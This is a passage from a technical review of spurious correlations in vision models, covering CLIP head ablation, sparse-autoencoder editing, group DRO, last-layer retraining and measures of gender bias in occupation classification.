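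Lin and colleagues chose the heads using about 1,000 captioned pictures and either gradient descent or a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best sets of heads over many rounds. The most effective sets usually contained 30% to 40% of all heads. After a similar search that included some ImageNet pictures, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.1% to 69.2% in ViT-B, from 72.6% to 74.1% in ViT-L and from 76.2% to 77.3% in ViT-H. Finding the right picture for a caption also became easier with everyday photographs but harder with pictures of formulas, computer code and written characters, for which the share of correct first choices fell from 17.1% to 14.6%.

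Lin and colleagues suggest that some of the heads encode spurious cues, but their main experiments don't measure worst-group accuracy. Their result is relevant here mainly as a second reason to use controls. If removing a third of the heads can improve CLIP on ordinary pictures, then a modest improvement on Waterbirds after an ablation could have the same general cause. The loss on formulas and code also shows that whether a head is harmful or useful depends on the pictures used to judge it.

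Their method does have an advantage over ablating direct contributions, because it changes the attention weights while the network is running, so later layers respond to the change. Applying it to the location heads would show how much of the background's remaining influence travels through those heads indirectly.

### Editing features instead of heads

A head can carry several kinds of information, and several heads can carry the same kind. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, therefore edit features instead of heads. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a token $x$ as a sum of directions from a long list, most of which it leaves unused for any given token:

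$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $n_j$ is a direction, $f_j(x)$ is its strength in this token, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to capture. If one direction stands for a water background, setting its strength to zero removes the part of the background captured by that direction from the token, whichever heads put it there.

Joseph and colleagues trained such autoencoders on every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32, some on ImageNet and others on CelebA and Waterbirds. They found directions that respond to land or water backgrounds, to blond hair and to writing in the picture. Only a minority of directions had a strong and specific influence on CLIP's output (1,322 of the 12,000 they examined in layer 11). In a comparison on a quarter of that layer, the directions still gave control over about 550 of 5,000 words in a test vocabulary, while single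 units of the original network did so for about 50.

They report that suppressing selected directions improved results on Waterbirds and CelebA, and that edits in the middle layers worked best. This fits the suspicion that ablating late heads misses some of the background information, because the network may have spread it over many tokens and heads by the last four layers. An edit in the middle layers can remove it before it reaches the late heads. The comparison with Gandelsman and colleagues is indirect, because both the model and the kind of edit differ.

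One weakness of the method is that the autoencoders used 300 to 700 directions at once for a single patch, compared with 20 to 50 for a word in the language model GPT-2. The information about a lake may therefore lie in dozens of directions, and the researcher has to find them all. The edit also leaves anything in $\epsilon(x)$ unchanged.

### Masking the background

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested on eight datasets whether hiding the background stops it from misleading CLIP. Their method groups the image patches by similarity, takes one group as the object, and blacks out the rest of the picture. CLIP then processes only half of the patches, which saves computation. They compared this with methods that drop half of the patches without masking anything, such as FastV, which keeps the patches that receive the most attention.

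| Dataset | Unaltered CLIP | Background masked | FastV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% | 59.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% | 26.2% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% | 75.6% |
| MetaShifts | 86.7% | 52.2% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% | 85.3% |
| Oxford Pets | 52.6% | 0.0% | 52.6% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies for ViT-L/14. Masking helped on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, where the cue is the scenery around a car, but sharply lowered accuracy on most of the other datasets. Average accuracy over all eight datasets fell from 79.9% to 48.2%, which suggests that the program often blacked out part of the object too.

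On Waterbirds, dropping patches without masking also raised worst-group accuracy, to between 57% and 63% depending on the method. As with the random heads, only part of the improvement comes from removing the background. The other datasets show that judging an intervention by Waterbirds alone would be misleading.

Zawish and Davy attribute the pattern to what they call *spurious inversion*. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, background patches match a general text such as "a photo of a bird" better than object patches do. They propose measuring this before using a model, and masking the background only where its patches match better. The sign of the measure agreed with the effect of masking on seven of the eight datasets.

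The measure is partly circular. When the researchers expect the cue to be in the background, the program treats as the object whichever group of patches matches the text least. It reverses this rule for datasets such as CelebA. Background patches will therefore match the text better almost automatically wherever the researchers expected a background cue, so the measure's sign may reflect their expectation more than a property of CLIP.

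Another result from the same study is better evidence. When the researchers kept only the half of the patches that best matched the text, without first choosing an object, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 50.8% to 18.5%. Evidently, the patches that best match the text do not reliably show the bird. They may not all show water or forest, though. Darcet and colleagues found that some background patches in other transformers store information about the whole image, and such patches might also match the text well.

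### Writing in the picture, and models other than CLIP

Text in an image can act as a cue in CLIP, because captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture. In a *typographic attack*, somebody writes a word such as "tiger" across a photo of something else, and CLIP may classify the photo as a tiger. Among the late heads of ViT-L, TextSpan labelled L22H8 with single letters, and letters also appear near the top of its list for L23H11.

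These labels show that the heads encode letters, but not that typographic attacks work through them. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated only the location heads. To test the letter heads, one could write wrong words on pictures, remove L22H8 and L23H11, and count how many answers change from the written word back to the object. Removing the same number of other late heads would serve as a control. Joseph and colleagues edited features in a similar way, suppressing directions that respond to writing, and report a better defence against these attacks than earlier methods. Their result shows that editing a network's internals can reduce its reliance on writing, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible.

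The decomposition can also be used on models other than CLIP. In an ordinary vision transformer, the final layer has a learned weight vector for each class, and the difference between two of these vectors can replace $u_{water} - u_{land}$. Researchers can then calculate each head's share of the score in the same way, and run Locate-Then-Correct's contrast between wrong and correct answers without any text. Only the TextSpan labels and the amplification depend on text vectors. The X-ray classifiers that Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied would be suitable if somebody first collected images in which the stamp and the diagnosis disagree.

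## What happens when the correlation changes: transfer and retraining experiments

Researchers can also change the data instead of intervening on the heads. They test a trained network on images where the cue no longer correlates with the label, or retrain all or part of the network so that it relies less on the cue. These experiments measure how much of the network's accuracy depends on the cue and show whether it had learned the core features at all.

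### Why a familiar test set hides the problem

Suppose a classifier is right on 97% of the images in which cue and label agree, and on 70% of the *mismatched* images, in which they disagree. If a share $m$ of the images is mismatched, its overall accuracy in percent is

$$A(m) = 97(1-m) + 70m = 97 - 27m$$

Accuracy is 95.7% when 5% of the images are mismatched and 83.5% when half are. A developer whose test images come from the same source as the training images sees only the first figure, where the 27-point drop on mismatched images lowers overall accuracy by little more than one point.

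A real network behaves the same way. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on each group of Waterbirds after standard training. The network correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its overall accuracy is 97.3% if the groups are weighted as in the training set, but 85.9% on the actual test set, where half of each kind of bird is on the wrong background. If every bird were on the wrong background, it would be about 73%.

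A test set with the training proportions also contains too few mismatched images to measure the weakness well. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a test set of 5,794 images would contain about 68 of them. An accuracy of 70% on 68 images has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their validation and test sets for this reason. They could do this only because they had made the images themselves.

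### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues took an existing method, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), and developed a more stable way to train large neural networks with it. The method replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

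Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group. After each image, it multiplies the weight of that image's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It updates the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with a high loss gain influence over training.

The results depended heavily on how long and how freely the network could train. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

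| Training settings | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to the end | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, standard training and group DRO both fitted almost every training image, so no group had a high loss and group DRO had little to correct. A strong regularisation penalty or a short training run prevents the network from memorising the exceptions to the correlation. Standard training then performs poorly on the small groups, while group DRO has to learn features that work for them too.

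After one pass through the training data, the standard network classified almost none of the worst group correctly, as one would expect if it learned the background first. But more than three quarters of the training birds are landbirds, so an early bias toward "landbird" probably contributed.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group (56 images) and 1.0 for the largest (3,498 images). Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C$ = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

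In a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for standard training. Sampling images equally from each group reached 88.0%, so most of the gain came from giving the groups equal influence. The group labels don't have to be exact. On CelebA, the researchers replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant traits, and group DRO still reached 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty.

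The same photographs and architecture can therefore produce a classifier that correctly labels more than 90% of the images in every Waterbirds group. The low scores of standard training came from its objective and settings, not from a lack of information in the photographs.

### Training twice

Group DRO requires someone to label the cue in every training image. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using the errors of a partly trained network to find the exceptions:

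1. Train a network in the standard way for a limited number of passes.
2. Collect the training images that it classifies wrongly.
3. Train a new network on all the images, with each of the collected ones repeated many times.

This method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% under standard training to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 7.6 points on CelebA.

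On Waterbirds, the collected images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But the published rates imply that about half of the roughly 257 collected images showed waterbirds on water, where the cue agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified these because waterbirds are rare in the training set. When they left these images out of the repeated set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. The method therefore corrects for the imbalance between waterbirds and landbirds as well as for the background cue.

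When the researchers replaced each collected image with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed (86.0%). The benefit came from how many images of each group the second network was trained on, not which ones.

The method still needs cue labels on the validation images to choose the number of passes and repetitions. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%. Labels on a tenth of the validation images, 119 pictures, were enough to reach 86.9%, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%.

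### Balancing the data and choosing the settings

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether such methods do better than plain balancing. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table shows worst-group test accuracy for a ResNet-50.

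| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Training twice | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Both classes drawn equally often | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| All groups drawn equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| All groups cut to the size of the smallest | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% |

The best result on Waterbirds came from cutting every group to 56 images, which left 224 of the original 4,795. So few images could be enough partly because the network had already learned from the many birds in ImageNet. On CelebA, the three methods that use group labels in training differ by no more than the variation between runs.

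The worst-group accuracy of standard training rose from the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first published to 85.5% without any change to the training objective, and training twice no longer had an advantage over it. Choosing the settings by worst-group accuracy is therefore a remedy by itself. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over four datasets (two of them text). They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

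That conclusion depends partly on the Waterbirds validation set, which is balanced by background, like the test set. A set of the same size with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single picture would change the measured accuracy for that group by seven points. Developers who hold back part of their own skewed data for validation would find it much harder to choose the right settings.

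### Retraining only the last layer

A network may fail on mismatched images because it never learned to recognise the bird, or because it learned both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished between these explanations. They trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested it on pictures with backgrounds and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey.

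| Training pictures | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a counterexample during training on Waterbirds, so nothing in its training data favoured using the bird over the background. Yet on images without a background, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds.

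The network in the last row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet its accuracy on pictures with scenery was about as low as the 73.8%. Unfamiliar clutter can therefore lower accuracy as much as a misleading cue can, and the 73.8% alone doesn't show which was responsible. The first row suggests that clutter isn't the main problem for networks trained with scenery, since balanced training gave 91.9%.

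These results led to a remedy called *deep feature reweighting*. The last layer of a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko and colleagues freeze the earlier layers and retrain only the last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 1.5, a sparrow in front of a lake scores −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so the classifier predicts "waterbird". In balanced data the background is uncorrelated with the label, so refitting the last layer moves the background feature's weight towards zero. With weights of 1 and 0, the same features give the sparrow a score of −1, and the classifier predicts "landbird".

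The remedy reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. In both cases the network had encoded the core features, such as the bird in Waterbirds, well enough but gave them too little weight. The same distinction between encoding a feature and relying on it applies to attention heads and spurious cues.

Pretraining may explain part of this, so Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious cue, appears above a harder object. When the cue matched the label in every training picture, the network misclassified every picture in the worst group. A new last layer could still identify the harder object with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the cue matched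 the label in 99% or 95% of training pictures, a new last layer could identify all three kinds of object. So a network can fail to learn core features when the cue always matches the label and is much simpler than the object.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This is plausible because a new last layer can only reweight the features it receives. If a single feature responds to both the disease and a chest drain, changing its weight cannot separate the two.

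### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly starts from the finding that networks already learn the core features, and differs in how it finds and suppresses the cue. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) do both during training. They average the network's final feature vectors within each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land gives a cue direction, and the difference between those for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. Their training loss penalises the last layer's weights for aligning with the cue direction and rewards them for aligning with the core direction.

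A theorem motivates the penalty. Let $s$ be the classifier's alignment with the cue direction times the length of that direction, and let $c$ be the same quantity for the core direction. In their simplified setting, the error in the worst group is usually

$$E = \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}c\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s$ = 1 and $c$ = 3, the error is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. Reducing $s$ to zero lowers it to $\Phi(-1.5)$, or 7%.

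Park and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. They list group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, but Sagawa and colleagues had earlier reached 91.4% with it. The improvement over well-tuned group DRO is therefore doubtful on Waterbirds, and it is about 2.5 points on CelebA.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, do without cue labels. Their method, CHORD, rests on the idea that a cue hidden in one network's features may stand out in another's. It begins with an ordinary trained classifier and several other pretrained networks, and proceeds as follows:

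1. In each network's features, compute the average vector of every class. Split each class into images that lie closest to their own class average and outliers that lie closer to another.
2. In the features of the original classifier, learn a rescaling that shrinks the difference between the two parts of each class.
3. Keep the classifier's own outliers that this rescaling moves back to their correct class. These are probably images in which the cue misled the classifier.
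4. Refit the last layer, drawing half of each batch from these images and half from the ordinary ones.

CHORD reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, slightly above last-layer retraining with cue labels. Replacing the six pretrained networks' splits with random ones lowered the CelebA figure to 75.3%, so the other networks contribute useful information. On the CheXpert chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 71.4%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6%.

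The Waterbirds result depends on cue labels more than it appears to. Li and colleagues refit the last layer on the validation images, which Sagawa and colleagues had balanced using their knowledge of the backgrounds. CelebA's validation set is not balanced in this way, so the CelebA result is better evidence that the method works without cue labels.

The CHORD results also cover a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. With its attention heads frozen, the rescaling and the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 79.0% to 89.4% on Waterbirds and from 39.7% to 87.4% on CelebA. The heads therefore already carried enough information about birds and hair. Even if some heads specialise in the cue, much of the harm occurred where the network combined their output into an answer.

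For CLIP, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, remove the cue from the image vector without any training on the task. The user names the cue, for example "water background". A pretrained sparse autoencoder then supplies candidate directions. The method, DIAL, selects those that are more active in images where CLIP detects the cue and that also resemble the cue's text vector. If $Q$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the corrected vector is

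$$e' = e - \lambda\, Q Q^{\top} e$$

where $e$ is the autoencoder's version of the image vector and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. DIAL applies this only to images that look suspicious because their vectors lie far from those of the other images with the same predicted class.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 68.7% for a ViT-L/14 and from 41.4% to 52.8% for a ViT-B/32. A variant that finds the cue automatically did about as well on the larger model (69.2%) but hardly helped the smaller one (42.3%). Another method, TIE, which uses a cue label for every image, reached 78.8% on the larger model and 71.4% on the smaller one. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that "water background" covers too many different scenes for a short description to capture.

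DIAL also helped on photographs of skin lesions, where worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.4%. On COVID-19 X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.3%. These figures match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, so the gain may come from a single image.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, also look for the cue automatically. They use an image-generating model to break each picture into separate concepts, train a simple classifier on those concepts, and treat the ones that most strongly drive its confident answers as spurious. They then apply group DRO to the inferred groups. The weak point is the assumption that the most influential concept is spurious, because in a dataset without a strong shortcut it could well be the object being classified, such as the bird.

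### Which methods need labels of the cue

The methods differ most in what someone has to know beforehand. The table gives worst-group accuracy from the papers that proposed or compared the methods, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Method | What needs cue labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Training images, and validation images for choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
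| Training twice (Liu and colleagues) | Validation images, for choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Groups cut to equal size (Idrissi and colleagues) | Training images, and validation images for choosing settings | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Held-out images, for refitting the layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Penalty on the cue direction (Park and colleagues) | Training images | 91.2% | 91.4% |
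| CHORD (Li and colleagues) | Nothing, though Waterbirds supplies balanced images | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| DIAL on CLIP ViT-L/14 (Yalavarthi and colleagues) | Nothing, but the user must name the cue | 68.7% | 85.2% |

DIAL's lower score on Waterbirds can't be compared fairly with the others, because all the other methods used a ResNet-50 trained on the task. On these two benchmarks, worst-group accuracy has risen only slightly above group DRO's 2019 result in six years. The main progress is that the newest methods come close to that result without labels.

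### More than one cue

The benchmarks each have one recorded cue, but ordinary photographs may have several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues built a set of car pictures with two cues, the scenery and an object beside the car, and found that methods which reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other.

Suppose, for example, that 10,000 training pictures contain two cues, the scenery and an object, and that each cue independently agrees with the label in 95% of them. The scenery is mismatched in 500 pictures, but in 475 of these the object still agrees with the label. If a developer gives those 500 pictures 19 times the weight, the scenery no longer predicts the label. The object still predicts it 95% of the time, so the network can reduce its loss on the upweighted pictures by relying on the object more. Gradient starvation would strengthen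 the effect, because the network can now use another easy feature to reduce the loss that it had been reducing with the scenery.

The usual evaluation would not reveal the change. Suppose the corrected network is right on 90% of pictures with mismatched scenery when the object agrees with the label, and on 50% when it doesn't. If the objects in the test set follow the training proportions, accuracy for mismatched scenery is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%. A developer who had started from 70% would report a large improvement, and the 50% would remain hidden, as the original weakness was.

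A high worst-group accuracy is therefore evidence only about the cues that define the groups. Methods that infer the cue from the network's errors have an advantage because the network may not use the cue that a person labels. But their published scores on Waterbirds and CelebA still measure success on one known cue.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy on new data was strongly correlated with accuracy on familiar data across many models and several kinds of distribution shift, though they also found exceptions. The CLIP models tested on animals in unusual places followed the same pattern, as the better models were more accurate on both common and uncommon backgrounds. If spurious cues were the main reason for failure on new data, one might expect the models that were most accurate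 on familiar data to do poorly elsewhere.

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, every remedy tested on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data. Standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, while group DRO had 93.5% and 91.4%.

Both results follow from how overall accuracy combines the two kinds of image. When a model gets better at recognising the object, it improves on matched and mismatched images alike, so its overall accuracy rises on both the familiar and the new images. When it only relies more on the cue, it gains on matched images and loses on mismatched ones. If 5% of the familiar images are mismatched, a gain of one point on the matched images outweighs any loss of less than 19 points on the mismatched ones. If half of the new images are mismatched,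 any loss of more than one point outweighs the same gain. Whether the two overall accuracies move together therefore depends on how the models differ and how far the correlation changes.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on new data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In 2024, Sanyal and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse this pattern, so that the models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues argued that many benchmarks that show accuracy on the line are misspecified. The shift in these benchmarks, they argued, doesn't change the spurious correlations enough to penalise models that use them.

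The Waterbirds figures support that argument. If the share of mismatched images rose only from 5% to 10%, the standard ResNet-50 would lose about 1.3 points and would still beat group DRO overall. A benchmark with this mild a shift would favour the model that relies more on the background. It would be a fair test for a developer who expects a mild shift, but would reveal little about how the models perform when the correlation reverses. Miller and colleagues' finding can still hold for the shifts that researchers had collected, since the criticism concerns what can be learned from those shifts.

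### When the cue persists in use

A cue that stays correlated with the label helps accuracy, and removing it lowers accuracy. The published figures for Waterbirds give a rough estimate of how many images must be mismatched, with a background that does not fit the bird, before removing the cue improves overall accuracy. With landbirds and waterbirds in their training proportions, the standard network's accuracy in percent is about $98.6 - 25.5m$, where $m$ is the fraction of mismatched images. For group DRO, only the average accuracy of 93.5% and the worst-group accuracy of 91.4% are available, which put its accuracy on mismatched images between 91.4% and 100%. The standard network is therefore more accurate overall than group DRO until between 17% and 21% of the images are mismatched.

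This estimate compares networks from two separate studies, so the exact threshold isn't reliable. But it suggests that group DRO would lower accuracy for a developer whose users photograph wild birds mostly in their usual habitats, by about four points if 5% of the birds are elsewhere. It would raise accuracy by at least five points if half the birds are outside their usual habitats, and by at least 18 if all of them are.

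## Errors that fall on some groups of people more than others

A developer who cares only about overall accuracy may reasonably keep a cue that still fits most of the pictures the classifier is used on. But when the pictures show people, it also matters whose pictures it misclassifies.

Sometimes the cue is a trait of the person in the picture. A classifier that treats gender as evidence about hair colour or occupation will make more mistakes on blond men and female doctors. In other cases, the cue is unrelated to the person's traits but appears more often in pictures of some groups than of others.

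Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner, and a classifier learns to treat the look of those images as a sign of disease. It detects 90% of the ill patients on portable-scanner images and 60% of those on images from a fixed scanner, whatever their age. Among ill patients, the portable scanner produced 80% of the images of people over 70 but only 20% of the images of younger people. The detection rates are then

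$$\text{over 70: } 0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 84\% \qquad \text{younger: } 0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 66\%$$

The miss rate is more than twice as high for younger patients as for older ones, although the classifier does not use age. The 18-point gap is the difference between the two groups in how often the cue appears (0.6) times the cue's effect on detection (30 points).

This classifier's features reveal a patient's age group because scanner type predicts it. Someone who found age there might train the classifier to ignore age, even though the scanner was the problem. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding such cues in medical image features, cites earlier work in which the scanner model strongly predicted whether a patient had a hip fracture. Whether a cue like that leads to unequal errors depends on which patients go to which scanner.

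### Measures of fairness

Let $Y$ be the true label (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), $\hat{Y}$ the classifier's answer and $A$ the group of people to which the patient belongs. *Equalised odds* requires that

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, A=a)$$

is the same for every $a$, both for ill patients ($y=1$) and for healthy ones ($y=0$). The table compares it with the other common measures.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups of people | Relation to worst-group accuracy |
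|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (independence) | The share of positive answers | No fixed relation; a perfect classifier violates it if the disease is more common in one group |
| Equalised odds (separation) | The rate of positive answers among the ill, and the same rate among the healthy | Compares the accuracies of which worst-group accuracy is the lowest |
| Equal opportunity | Only one of these two rates, usually the one whose errors do more harm | Leaves out the accuracies for the other label |
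| Calibration by group (a form of sufficiency) | The meaning of a score: of the people who score 70%, 70% are ill | No direct relation; it concerns scores, not final answers |

With two labels and two groups of people, there are four accuracies. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, while equalised odds compares the two groups' accuracies for each label. If worst-group accuracy is 90%, neither gap can exceed 10 percentage points. But a gap can be zero even when accuracy is low. If a classifier detects 90% of ill men and 80% of ill women, and a developer degrades it until it detects 78% of both, the gap disappears although detection is worse for both groups, a decline that worst-group accuracy would show.

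### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, which Ziwei Liu and colleagues published in 2015. A labelling company marked 40 yes-or-no traits in each photograph, including blond hair, glasses and gender. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists hair colour and gender in CelebA beside Waterbirds as a classic demonstration of a spurious cue. The classifier's task is to decide whether the person is blond. The training set has these groups:

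| | Not blond | Blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 | 24.2% |
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 2.0% |

Gender affects the answer differently here than the background does in Waterbirds. A classifier that saw only the person's gender would always answer "not blond", because most of the women aren't blond either, and it would be right for 85% of the training set. Gender is useful only in combination with the hair. If a man and a woman have hair that looks the same in the picture, the odds that the label is "blond" are about 15 times as high for the woman. A network that has learned this will tend to misclassify blond men when their hair colour is hard to judge.

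This happened under standard training, and group DRO largely corrected it. The test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 88% in this group has a margin of error of about five points. Small differences between remedies on CelebA are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

Yeo and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments on CLIP because they found no significant gender bias in unaltered CLIP on this task. CLIP was not trained on the CelebA labels, so there was no particular reason for it to learn this association, although it did learn others.

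### Where CLIP's gender associations come from

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of people in captioned web pictures used to train several CLIP models. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated what share of the pictures whose captions mention the category showed women. They compared this share with how much closer CLIP places the category's text vector to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

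A straight line relating CLIP's gender associations to how often men and women appear with each word in the training data explained 57% to 71% of the variation between categories, depending on the test pictures. This is good evidence that the associations largely follow the training data. It doesn't show that changing the data would change CLIP by the same amount, because the researchers didn't retrain it. The gender labels, which a classifier assigned from people's appearance, also cover only two genders. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few pictures of non-white people appeared with each category.

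### Gender heads in CLIP

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads through which such associations affect CLIP's answers. They had a CLIP ViT-L/14 choose between 42 occupations for each of 25,416 photographs from FACET, a dataset that records each person's occupation, gender and age group. The model was right for 64.3% of the photographs. It classified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors. It recognised 83.1% of the female nurses but only 44.9% of the male nurses, and classified 20.1% of the male nurses as doctors.

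To measure how strongly CLIP's answers depend on gender, they used *Cramér's V*. Let $O_{gk}$ be the number of people of gender $g$ to whom CLIP assigned occupation $k$, and $E_{gk}$ the number one would expect if gender made no difference. With $N$ people, $G$ genders and $K$ occupations,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{g,k} \frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}} \qquad\qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

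V is 0 if CLIP distributes its answers identically for men and women, and 1 if the two genders never receive the same answer. CLIP called about 67 of the 180 male doctors "doctor", 71 "nurse" and 42 something else. For the 179 female doctors, the numbers were 24, 140 and 15. If gender made no difference, CLIP would have called about 106 of the men "nurse" instead of 71. Squaring each of the six differences between actual and expected counts, dividing by the expected count and adding the results gives a $\chi^2$ of about 56 and a V of $\sqrt{56/359}$ = 0.39. The published value, which counts each of the other occupations separately, is 0.399.

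V measures violations of equalised odds among people with the same true occupation. Unlike worst-group accuracy, it doesn't depend on which answers are correct. For example, if CLIP called every male doctor a nurse and every female doctor a seller, V would be 1 and accuracy would be zero for both groups.

Yasser and colleagues report a V of 0.381 for all occupations together. This can't be an average over the occupations with a significant gender difference, because only two of these have a V above 0.3. It probably comes from pooling all the photographs. If so, part of it reflects the different jobs men and women have in FACET, and even a perfect classifier would have a V above zero. The pooled figure would then be closer to a measure of demographic parity.

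### Choosing and removing the heads

The researchers described each occupation, gender and age group with five short phrases and averaged the phrases' text vectors. They then averaged each head's output over all photographs of an occupation and compared the result with these text vectors. A head became a candidate if its output was closer to one demographic description than to the others by a set margin, and if its similarity to the occupation's description reached a set minimum. The researchers tried 2,400 pairs of these two thresholds, ablated the heads that each pair selected, and kept the pair that gave the lowest V without lowering accuracy.

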